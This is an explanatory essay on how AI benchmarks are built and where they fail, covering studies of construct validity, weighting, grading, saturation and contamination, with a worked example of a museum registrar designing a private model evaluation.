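In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers build benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for new tests of language models. After an AI model screened out many unsuitable papers, 29 experts read the rest and kept 445.

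| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Used statistical tests or error estimates to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Among the papers that defined the ability, 47.8% used a definition that other researchers would dispute. Disputed definitions are hard to avoid with a word like "harmlessness", but readers need to know which meaning the test uses.

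*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the 16% figure doesn't mean all the reported differences are noise. A gap of 30 points on a thousand questions is real even if nobody calculated an error bar. The review's figures are also approximate, because two experts who reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Baack and colleagues (2026) point out that the results companies highlight at a release are probably a selection from all the tests they ran.

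Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the ability, and say what the test leaves out.
- Measure that ability and nothing else.
- Choose questions that represent the whole range of tasks.
- Explain the limits of any reused data.
- Prepare for the questions to leak into training data.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Study the mistakes models make.
- Explain why the test measures what it is meant to.

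In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean recounts that one academic who reviewed the study called these, in some sense, "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". They are harder to follow than they look. Bean's team applied them to GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths word problems, and judged it a generally valid test of school maths. But solving the problems takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and a single score doesn't separate these skills. Models also did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data.

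The advice to measure one ability and nothing else is the hardest to check by reading a paper. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked it by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks of the same ability should rank the models more similarly than two benchmarks of different abilities do, but often they didn't. Reasoning benchmarks and knowledge benchmarks agreed with each other about as well as benchmarks within each group did.

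Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, having the same answer format and type of grader predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same ability. So two tests meant to measure how well models follow instructions could rank models differently if a program scores one and a model judge scores the other.

The BBQ benchmark is meant to detect social bias. It asks, for example, who is strong after saying only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy scores ranked models in an order closer to that of reasoning tests than to that of other bias tests. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make a model good at many unrelated tests. Their results therefore show that these benchmarks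 do little to separate reasoning from knowledge, but they don't prove that the two are the same thing.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. It gives nine reasons for caution, including weak construct validity, companies' efforts to game their scores, and the habit of judging a model by a single round of testing. In one example, a model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays was recognising the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Because the researchers looked for criticism, their review doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

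### Can benchmarks be repaired?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, believes they are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised researchers to lock their test questions away, but the researchers put them on the internet, competed on them for years, and still made progress.

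Hardt explains that the rankings carried over to new data even though the scores did not. Researchers retrained the best-known image models on a deliberately messy set of web images, built to be as different as possible from the standard ImageNet collection, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Hardt thinks language models have broken this in several ways. Nobody outside a company knows what its model was trained on, so a weaker model may win because its training included more questions like those on the test. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same practice material just before the test. This would help researchers find the model with the most potential, but a museum has to use the model as the company sells it. If one model does better because it was trained on more loan agreements, the museum may be happy to benefit.

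Benchmarks now also combine many tasks into one ranking, and Hardt points out that adding weak models can change which strong model comes first. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average position across three tasks, and model A beats model B on the first two but loses on the third. A's average is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Two weak models then join the ranking. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's positions become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's average stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores avoids this problem, but someone has to decide how much each task counts.

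Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, places the difficulty earlier, in deciding what to measure. Raising scores is expensive, but AI developers know much better how to do that than how to create meaningful tests for the strongest models. Bean's findings fit this view, since so many benchmark papers either did not define the ability they tested or used a disputed definition.

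### Twelve tasks, twenty rules and 300 pages

Suppose the museum sends its exhibition on tour. The registrar, who manages the loans, has 300 pages of contracts with lenders, host museums, insurers and shippers. In one prompt, the registrar gives a model all the contracts and 20 style rules and asks for twelve documents. Four require careful checking: a table of deadlines, a list of contradictions between the contracts, the insured value at each venue, and a payment schedule. The other eight are mostly writing, such as letters to lenders and a briefing for the couriers. The museum wants a test that shows which of two models is better at this task.

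The registrar first has to decide **what ability the test should measure**. "Following complex instructions" is too vague to guide later decisions about the test. "Producing tour documents that the registrar can correct in two hours" is narrower and easier to check. The museum cares about this one task, but Burnham (2026), in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, thinks a good benchmark should ask more than whether AI can do one specific task. That makes sense for a research group that follows AI progress.

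The definition also determines which obstacles are unfair. If some of the contracts are blurred photocopies, a model may fail because it can't read them, so Bean's team would want to test reading separately or supply clean text. But if the museum's contracts are usually blurred, reading them is part of the job.

The next step is to decide **which real prompts the test should represent**. The registrar could list the tours of the past five years and pick some at random, rather than use whichever tour has the tidiest files. In Bean's review, 12% of benchmarks used only data that was easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. Such data can give misleading results. For instance, an exam that bans calculators contains numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles awkward numbers.

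A popular benchmark may also have little to do with a particular user's work. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Dan Luu looked at two coding benchmarks that people cite to prove their favourite model is best. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 by 67% to 54% on DeepSWE, while Senior SWE-Bench ranked Opus 4.8 above even the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Going mostly by the tasks' names and programming languages, Luu found that about one of DeepSWE's 113 tasks resembled Luu's own work from the past year.

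**Who writes the reference answers** matters most for the four checking tasks. The registrar will probably miss some contradictions, as the specialists in *DeepFact* missed errors, so it would be safer for two people to list the contradictions separately and compare their lists. A model could suggest more, but it should not be one of the models being tested or closely related to one, because the reference answers might then favour that tested model.

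### Two choices that change the winner

The registrar also has to decide **how much each task counts**. If all 20 style rules apply to all twelve documents, there are 240 style checks. Five content checks per document add only 60, so style would make up 80% of the score if every check counted equally. The registrar therefore scores each document out of 100, with most of the points for content, and averages the twelve scores.

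| Average score | Eight writing tasks | Four checking tasks | All tasks equal | Checking tasks count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 80.0 | 72.0 |
| Model B | 80 | 75 | 78.3 | 77.0 |

Model A wins if all tasks count equally, and model B wins if a checking task counts three times as much as a writing task. Both weightings are reasonable. The registrar may find it much easier to improve a dull letter than to find a missing deadline, but a colleague who has to write all the letters might disagree. The ranking changes once a checking task counts more than one and a third times as much as a writing task, so the museum would have to be quite sure of its weights to call either model the winner.

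A plain average is also a choice of weights. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) notes that, with averaging, poor results on any one task can ruin a model's chances of ranking well. It helps to report the separate scores as well. When Zhou and Shbita changed the prompts they gave a small model for drawing software diagrams, its score for logic rose from 68 to 81 while its combined score fell. Someone who saw only the combined score would have rejected a change that improved the model's logic.

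Another question is **whether an early mistake counts again in every task it spoils**. Suppose model C's only mistake is a wrong return date in the table of deadlines, which carries over into the payment schedule, the couriers' briefing and a letter to the lender. Model D gets the date right but makes one unrelated mistake in each of two documents.

If the grader fails every document that contains a mistake, C passes 8 of 12 and D passes 10. If the grader counts a mistake only where it first appears, C passes 11 and D still passes 10.

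The right rule depends on how the museum works. If the registrar checks the table of deadlines before using anything else, C has made one mistake that is easy to put right. If the documents go out the same afternoon, the lender and the couriers will both have the wrong date. Counting the mistake once makes grading slower, because the grader has to work out what the payment schedule should be given the wrong date, as a maths examiner does when giving marks for correct working that starts from a wrong number.

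The registrar could instead give the model a correct table and run the later tasks again. That would show whether the model can do those tasks, but not how it handles all the tasks together in one prompt.

### Conflicting rules and unexpected answers

The registrar may discover **two instructions that conflict**. For example, one style rule limits letters to a page, and another requires them to quote in full any clause they mention, but one insurance clause is longer than a page. Any letter that mentions that clause will fail at least one of the two checks, however good the model is.

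Removing one of the rules would make the scores cleaner, but the test would be easier than the museum's real prompts. The registrar could keep both rules and say in the prompt which one has priority, to test whether the model follows that instruction. Or the registrar could leave the conflict unexplained and decide beforehand what counts as a good response. For example, a response could get full credit if it follows either rule and mentions the conflict, and no credit if it shortens the clause without saying so.

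The test must also **credit valid alternatives**. If a contract requires an object to be returned three weeks after closing, a model might write "three weeks after closing" or give the actual date. It might report two clashing clauses as one contradiction or as two. In Bean's review, 81% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer. Exact matching would reject some of these responses unless the answer key listed them all.

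Senior SWE-Bench fails a solution if it is at least twice as long as the reference. Luu found a task in which the reference changed a single line of code. Opus 4.7 wrote what looked to Luu like the same code, but spread it over several lines to make it easier to read, and the benchmark failed it for lack of taste.

Nobody will think of every good answer in advance. After the first round of grading, the registrar could reread the failed answers without knowing which model wrote them, add any valid alternatives to the key, and regrade everything. Lampa objects to changing the criteria after the results are in, but here the registrar can't use the changes to help a favourite model.

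### Runs and hours

**The number of runs the test needs** depends on the size of the gap between the models and how much their scores vary. If each model's score typically varies by 5 points from run to run, detecting the 5-point gap that appears when checking tasks count triple takes about 16 runs per model at the usual standard (5% significance level and 80% power). Detecting the 1.7-point gap under equal weights would take about 140 runs per model.

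Even 140 runs would show only which model is better on this one tour. The grader also adds variation. When Luu had the same model judge regrade saved solutions from Senior SWE-Bench ten times, the new verdict on whether a solution was "tasteful" differed from the official one 23% of the time. Using a different judge cut the number of solutions judged tasteful by more than half.

**Expert time** probably sets the real limit. These are rough guesses for one tour, with 16 runs of each model:

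| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Read the contracts, at three minutes a page | 15 |
| Write answers and rubrics for twelve tasks | 24 |
| Second person checks the answers independently | 20 |
| Grade 32 answers, at an hour and a half each | 48 |
| Total | 107 |

At $100 an hour, the test costs $10,700. A test with ten tours and three runs per model would provide much more information about future tours, but would take 680 hours and cost $68,000.

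A model judge could do some of the grading, but someone would still have to grade a sample by hand to correct the judge's bias. Hardt writes that when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would. In that case, a model judge would save at most 24 of the 48 hours of grading and none of the preparation time.

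Another way to save time is to have only one person grade each answer. Hardt's research group reports in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that when graders are unreliable, the best way to compare models is to collect one judgement per item and spend the rest of the effort on more items. That advice fits short questions better than this test, where each new tour takes 59 hours to prepare.

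Other ways of saving money have drawbacks too. In a talk at AI Engineer (2026), Heiner, speaking for the data company Surge, warned that cheaper workers may lack the expertise to recognise a hard problem, and that tasks written by AI may reproduce the limits of current models. Surge's solution is to pay for strong workers. Surge supplies such work, so it has an interest in saying this, but the museum's estimate also supports paying for expertise, since most of the hours need someone who understands the contracts.

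### Why the finished test ages

The finished test may not stay useful for long. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

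*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that as models improve, easy questions are the first to stop being useful. Once both models always get nine of the registrar's twelve documents right, only the other three can distinguish them, but all twelve still take time to grade.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that 42.9% of those less than two years old could no longer separate the leading models well, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. This surprisingly small difference suggests that many benchmarks stop separating the leading models early or are too easy from the start.

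*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends making a new benchmark hard enough that the best models score between 0.1% and 10%, which keeps it useful for longer. That wouldn't suit the museum, because if both models fail nearly everything, the registrar still won't know which one to use for this year's tour.

Tests also become less reliable over time because their questions leak into training data. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check of GPT-4 on problems from a programming competition site. The model regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

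Keeping questions secret protects a test from leaks, but the test can still become too easy as models improve. Four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and these had saturated about as much as the public ones, though four is too few to show much. Test makers can also keep adding questions that current models get wrong, but Hardt's group proved that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds, so this doesn't guarantee a good test either.

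### A small private test

Few people can spend 107 hours choosing a model. A cheaper version keeps the parts of the procedure that cost little:

1. Pick ten finished pieces of work, at random if possible.
2. Write about five criteria for each before running any model, and mark those that would make an answer unusable.
3. Ask a colleague to run each request three times with each model, in a new conversation every time, and remove the models' names.
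4. Grade the answers in random order, then find out which model wrote which.

Finished work is useful because some of its difficulties are already known. The registrar may remember the deadline that everyone overlooked last year, which makes a good criterion. Grading all 60 answers at ten minutes each would take ten hours. Even with the names removed, a regular user may recognise a model's style.

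Such a test can reveal a large difference between models on the registrar's own work. If one model has the better average on nine of the ten requests, the result is unlikely to be luck, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. With eight out of ten, the figure is 11%, and the registrar should probably choose by price or convenience. The registrar can also rule out a model quickly, without statistics, if it makes serious errors often, such as leaving out a whole document in six of its 30 answers.

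The test can't show that a model is safe to use without checking its answers. Even if none of a model's 30 answers contains a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be close to 10%, or higher if the three answers to the same request tend to go wrong together. The test will usually miss a small difference between models, and its results may not hold for another museum, or even for the same museum's press office.

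The registrar should keep the requests off the internet and check that the companies won't train on them. It also makes sense to occasionally replace requests that every model now handles well.
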